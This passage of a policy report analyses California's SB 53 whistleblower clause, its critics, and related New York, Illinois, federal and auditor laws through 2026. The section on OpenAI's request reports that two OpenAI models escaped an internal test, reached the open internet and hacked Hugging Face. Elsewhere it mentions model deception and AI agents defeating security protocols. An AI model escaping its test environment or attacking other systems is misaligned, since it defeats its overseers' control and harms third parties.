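The Senate passed the much smaller spring version without opposition. It accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan. That day, Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) still described the bill as protecting "workers and contractors at AI developers". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

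## How the enacted clause was judged, copied and reopened

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the researchers who examined its whistleblower clause closely thought it protected too few people, but one early critic thought it would make employees too hard to dismiss. During 2026, New York, Illinois and Congress took different approaches to AI whistleblowers and safety, and California returned to the subject after two OpenAI models escaped from a test.

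Some early reactions were favourable. An explainer by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed whistleblower protections first among the measures the law introduced. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the protections "robust" and linked them to the backlash over OpenAI's exit agreements. That description is fair for employees who report a breach of the act, but too generous for those who report dangers that break no law.

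### Knowing whether the clause applies

LawAI concluded that SB 53 had achieved "only partial success" on whistleblowing. Its main worry was the definition of a covered employee. Read broadly, the term includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. Read narrowly, it includes only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

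LawAI also gave the best defence of the limit, which is that the people responsible for these risks are usually best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. That argument supports treating the billing engineer differently, but not excluding the freelance tester.

Employees may also be unsure whether their employer is a frontier developer. On 26 January 2026, LawAI could identify only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. More companies have probably passed the computing threshold since then, and some may already have passed it by then without saying so. Employees could tell from a posted notice of their rights, but a company that believed it was below the threshold would not post one.

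The anonymous internal channel has a related weakness. SB 53 doesn't bar a company from trying to identify who sent a report. A company that opens the channel only to covered employees also has fewer people to suspect. A report about a pathogen test might have only five or six possible senders. LawAI added that the act does not define a "reasonable" channel, so a company could have it run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

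### The size of the danger

LawAI called the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries unprecedented, and pointed out that a forecast of 49 deaths would fall below it. It contrasted this with New York law, which can protect a report of significant harm to one person. It also objected to the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, because a model might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents at different times.

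Suppose a widely used model gives dangerous medical advice, and a covered employee expects the advice to kill 200 users over a year. The deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the act's list of catastrophic conduct, so she would need to find a violation of law to report for the clause to protect her.

Two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, made a similar complaint in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025). She welcomed the internal channel and the notice of rights but thought the definitions would make lawsuits long and expensive. She cited the atomic bomb tests in Nevada as an example of what the exclusion for lawful federal activity could leave out, since the tests were lawful but caused deaths and damaged people's health.

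Some of her other criticisms do not match the text. She described the clause as protecting employees who "warn the public", but it does not protect them for doing that. She listed three of the four kinds of critical safety incident and left out deception by a model, the only kind that requires no actual harm. Like Winshell in the San Francisco Public Press, she also treated the clause as if such an incident must happen before an employee can speak up, but the incidents only help define who is covered.

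Luskin also wrote that requiring more than a good-faith belief departs from standard whistleblower law. But "reasonable cause to believe" is the standard in section 1102.5, and LawAI considers it friendly to whistleblowers. SB 53 is unusual instead in how much harm the employee must have reasonable cause to expect.

### What an employee can win

LawAI criticised SB 53 for leaving the existing $10,000 penalty for retaliation unchanged, when breaking the transparency rules can cost a company $1 million. The retaliation penalty is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

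Even this penalty may not apply in every case. LawAI took the figure from section 1102.5, but the protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is in a separate section of the Labor Code. A company that dismissed the safety evaluator for reporting such a danger could argue that it owed no fixed penalty.

LawAI and Luskin disagree about damages, which would matter much more to a well-paid researcher. LawAI wrote that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages. Luskin replied, in effect, that the act spells out injunctions and attorney's fees but not back pay, compensation or punitive damages. She is right about the wording, but LawAI may still be right that a whistleblower could get damages, because the act preserves remedies available under other California laws.

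One such remedy is a lawsuit for wrongful discharge, which California allows when a dismissal violates public policy. Luskin thinks employees might find this easier to use than the clause. A judge would still have to identify the policy that the dismissal violated, but an employee who had reported a danger that broke no law could now point to SB 53.

Luskin also noticed that SB 53 allows arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Such agreements could keep the dispute and the danger out of public view. They could also delay an answer on who is a covered employee, because an arbitrator's decision does not bind the courts.

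Both critics wanted stronger confidentiality for employees who go to the state. The hotline statute already protects a caller's name during the initial review, and the Attorney General may not publish anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. LawAI therefore overstated the problem when it wrote that the route to the Attorney General has no confidentiality requirements. But neither rule clearly prevents officials from naming the employee to the company during a later investigation.

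LawAI also noted that SB 53, unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, does not protect whistleblowers' family members. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI, an employee may fear for a spouse's job as well as her own.

### The complaint that the clause protects too much

*More on SB 53*, a September 2025 post in the newsletter Out of Control, criticized the clause from the other side. It appeared after legislators had added the term "covered employee" to the bill but before they passed it. According to the post, some people had nicknamed the bill the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act".

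Its main argument is that the clause works as a "layoff shield". A covered employee who expects to lose her job could file a whistleblower claim and ask for an injunction. Because the standard for granting an injunction is low and an appeal does not suspend the injunction, the company might have to keep employing her for months, or pay her to settle, even if her claim was weak.

This could happen, but the clause makes it harder than the post suggests. The employee must have made a protected disclosure before the company acted against her, and the judge needs some reason to think the company acted because of it. The company may still dismiss her for unrelated reasons. California's general whistleblower law already offered similar injunctions to employees who report violations of the law, so SB 53 extended an existing remedy to reports of dangers that break no law.

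The post proposed four changes:

- requiring initial evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal;
- limiting emergency orders to matters such as pay and reinstatement;
- making employees post a bond, or pay the company's costs, if they bring a bad claim;
- letting companies appeal against an injunction quickly.

The clause already largely includes the first. The second would hurt employees little, since a dismissed researcher doesn't usually need an order about how to run a model. The bond would hurt employees most, because they would have to find the money just after losing their salaries. A faster appeal is the best of the four, because it would shorten the effect of a mistaken order without making it harder for an employee with a good claim to get an order.

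The post also objected to the quarterly reports on internal warnings that large developers must give to their officers and directors. It called them a "goldmine" for lawyers, who could use them in all kinds of corporate lawsuits to show that directors knew of a problem. It predicted that companies would respond with careful box-ticking, and argued that the reports should go to an audit or ethics committee and be protected by legal privilege.

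LawAI regards the same reports as one of the channel's most important features, because they let the board see what worries employees and check that managers respond. The reports are largely meant to make it hard for directors to claim ignorance. But the post identified a real risk that managers who fear a lawsuit will write summaries so cautious that a director cannot tell a serious warning from a minor one.

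### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, relies on the state's general whistleblower law instead of a special clause for AI workers. LawAI explains that the general law protects contractors as well as employees and covers serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

New York law would therefore probably have protected the billing engineer and the freelance tester if they had reported the pathogen result. They would not have had to show that they were responsible for safety incidents or that more than 50 people could die. But most workers like them would have to work in New York to benefit, and California's rules apply only to people with California employment contracts.

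New York's approach suggests that California legislators could instead have extended section 1102.5 to cover reports of serious dangers. That would have protected employees in every industry and avoided the argument over what counts as an AI catastrophe. But it would also have affected every employer in the state, so the opposition would probably have been much larger.

Illinois addressed a different weakness by requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law in July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety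 frameworks and incident reporting.

California's Assembly removed mandatory audits from SB 53 in August 2025. That November, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the result in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the state had no systematic way to verify that companies kept their commitments, and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

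Annual audits make a state less dependent on whistleblowers but do not replace them. An auditor mostly sees the records that a company provides, and an employee may know about a test that someone left out.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California Senate. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect more people than California's clause, which it did not copy.

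In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compared the bill with best practice. They supported the bill but found several gaps. The table compares the main features they described with California's clause.

| Subject | SB 53's whistleblower clause | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| People | Covered employees | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
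| Dangers that break no law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security |
| Breaches of law | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law related to AI |
| Members of Congress as recipients | Unclear | Included |
| Early injunction | Available | Not included |
| Money for the employee | Attorney's fees; damages not specified | Double back pay, compensation and legal costs |
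| Arbitration agreements | Allowed | Cannot block a claim |

The federal bill has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but it protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues objected that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. California's clause has no such requirement, so the safety evaluator can report the pathogen result even if her managers have already met about it.

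The federal bill also excludes violations of state law. An employee who told federal officials that her company had ignored its published safety framework would be reporting a breach of SB 53, and the bill would not protect her on that ground. She could still use California's protections. Gitau and colleagues proposed adding state AI laws to the bill and letting courts grant early injunctions on reasonable cause. The second proposal resembles the California provision that the Out of Control newsletter had called a layoff shield.

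California's clause is ahead of the federal bill in one respect. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the bill would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement after an employee has spoken up. It would do little for someone still deciding whether to speak. They cite a March report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, found that sweeping agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know this.

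Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule against merely imposing a silencing agreement. SB 53 already has a similar ban on entering into such agreements, for covered employees. But the SEC has staff to enforce its rule and has imposed large fines, including one of $18 million, while California's act does not clearly assign enforcement to anyone.

Neither law expressly mentions equity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They proposed a sentence that would define taking back equity as retaliation. That sentence would be just as useful in California, where a court might decide that threatening to take back equity is retaliation, but an employee cannot be sure.

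The bill had made little progress by the summer of 2026. PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it with the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where it was first sent. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists what is probably this amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had not voted on it but could take it up later.

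The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft dated 2 June, also has a section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, alongside rules on transparency and independent audits.

### Protection for auditors' employees

California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. The register must open by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

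AB 1405 kept its whistleblower protection. A 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, describes a ban on stopping an auditor's employees from going to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or a state website for reporting misconduct. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contains the same ban and also forbids retaliation.

The wording of AB 1405 closely resembles that of SB 1047. Both bills name the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner, and both forbid employers to silence staff "through terms and conditions of employment". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had helped expand SB 1047's clause in 2024, wrote AB 1405. Part of the vetoed bill's language became law through AB 1405.

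But the protection is much narrower than SB 1047's. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the auditor has broken AB 1405, for example by auditing its own work or using incompetent staff. AB 1405 does not protect her if she reports discovering during an audit that the developer's model can help a beginner make a pathogen. SB 53 does not protect her either, because she works for the auditor. She could use section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that someone had broken the law.

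The auditor must give its findings to the developer, but AB 1405 does not require it to send them to the state. An auditor's employee who knows that a developer ignored a serious finding might therefore have no safe way to say so. Sayidali and colleagues found a similar gap in the federal proposals, which leave out many outside testers and unpaid academics. Companies can punish these people by cutting off their access to the models.

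### OpenAI's request and the governor's order

In late July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the rules to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require both monitoring of those models for serious incidents and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin's account of the request includes no change to the whistleblower clause.

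The request could still help whistleblowers. If OpenAI had kept the July hack secret and had no duty to disclose it, its silence alone would not have broken SB 53. A covered employee who told the Attorney General could have argued that a model able to hack another company on its own posed a catastrophic risk, since the definition includes both autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. But the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect enormous harm, beyond the theft of another database.

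Under the duties OpenAI proposed, failing to monitor a model in training would violate the law. Any employee could then report the failure under section 1102.5, as they could have reported breaches of SB 1047's safety duties.

Newsom's 18 September order on AI safety, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), could have the same effect. Its introduction describes SB 53 as setting baseline requirements and refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reported that the order told agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including the idea of a "kill switch".

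Two months later, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Section 1102.5 will protect employees who report breaches of those standards only if the standards become statutes or regulations rather than remaining recommendations.

### Who will assess the reports

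A report can be safe to make and still achieve nothing. LawAI urged California to give the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services access to specialists who could evaluate warnings about AI. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), which draws on an analysis of SB 53, treats having an agency with the power to act as at least as important as protecting the whistleblower.

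*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published for the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November, gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, had also worked on the governor's expert report. The summary recommends evaluating AI systems better, giving the government enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. It does not mention whistleblowers.

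Their concern with how officials should sort incident information also applies to employees' tips, because assessing a tip about a pathogen test takes the same expertise as assessing a company's report about one. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, a small sign that the office is acquiring technical staff. But covered employees still cannot safely warn the office about a danger that breaks no law.

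### A dismissal and the first official count

In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety weeks earlier. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not report that she invoked SB 53.

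Her case shows that a safety title may help little under the clause. Even if she was a covered employee, harm to children from a product would count as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident of a listed kind met the casualty or damage threshold. She would be in a stronger position if she told a manager that she reasonably believed the launch would violate a law, because section 1102.5 protects such reports.

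From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymised annual summary of reports made under the clause, which will be the state's first official account of them. The summary may leave out reports from people who are not covered employees, such as a billing engineer who reports a breach. The act does not require it to explain what the state did about each report.
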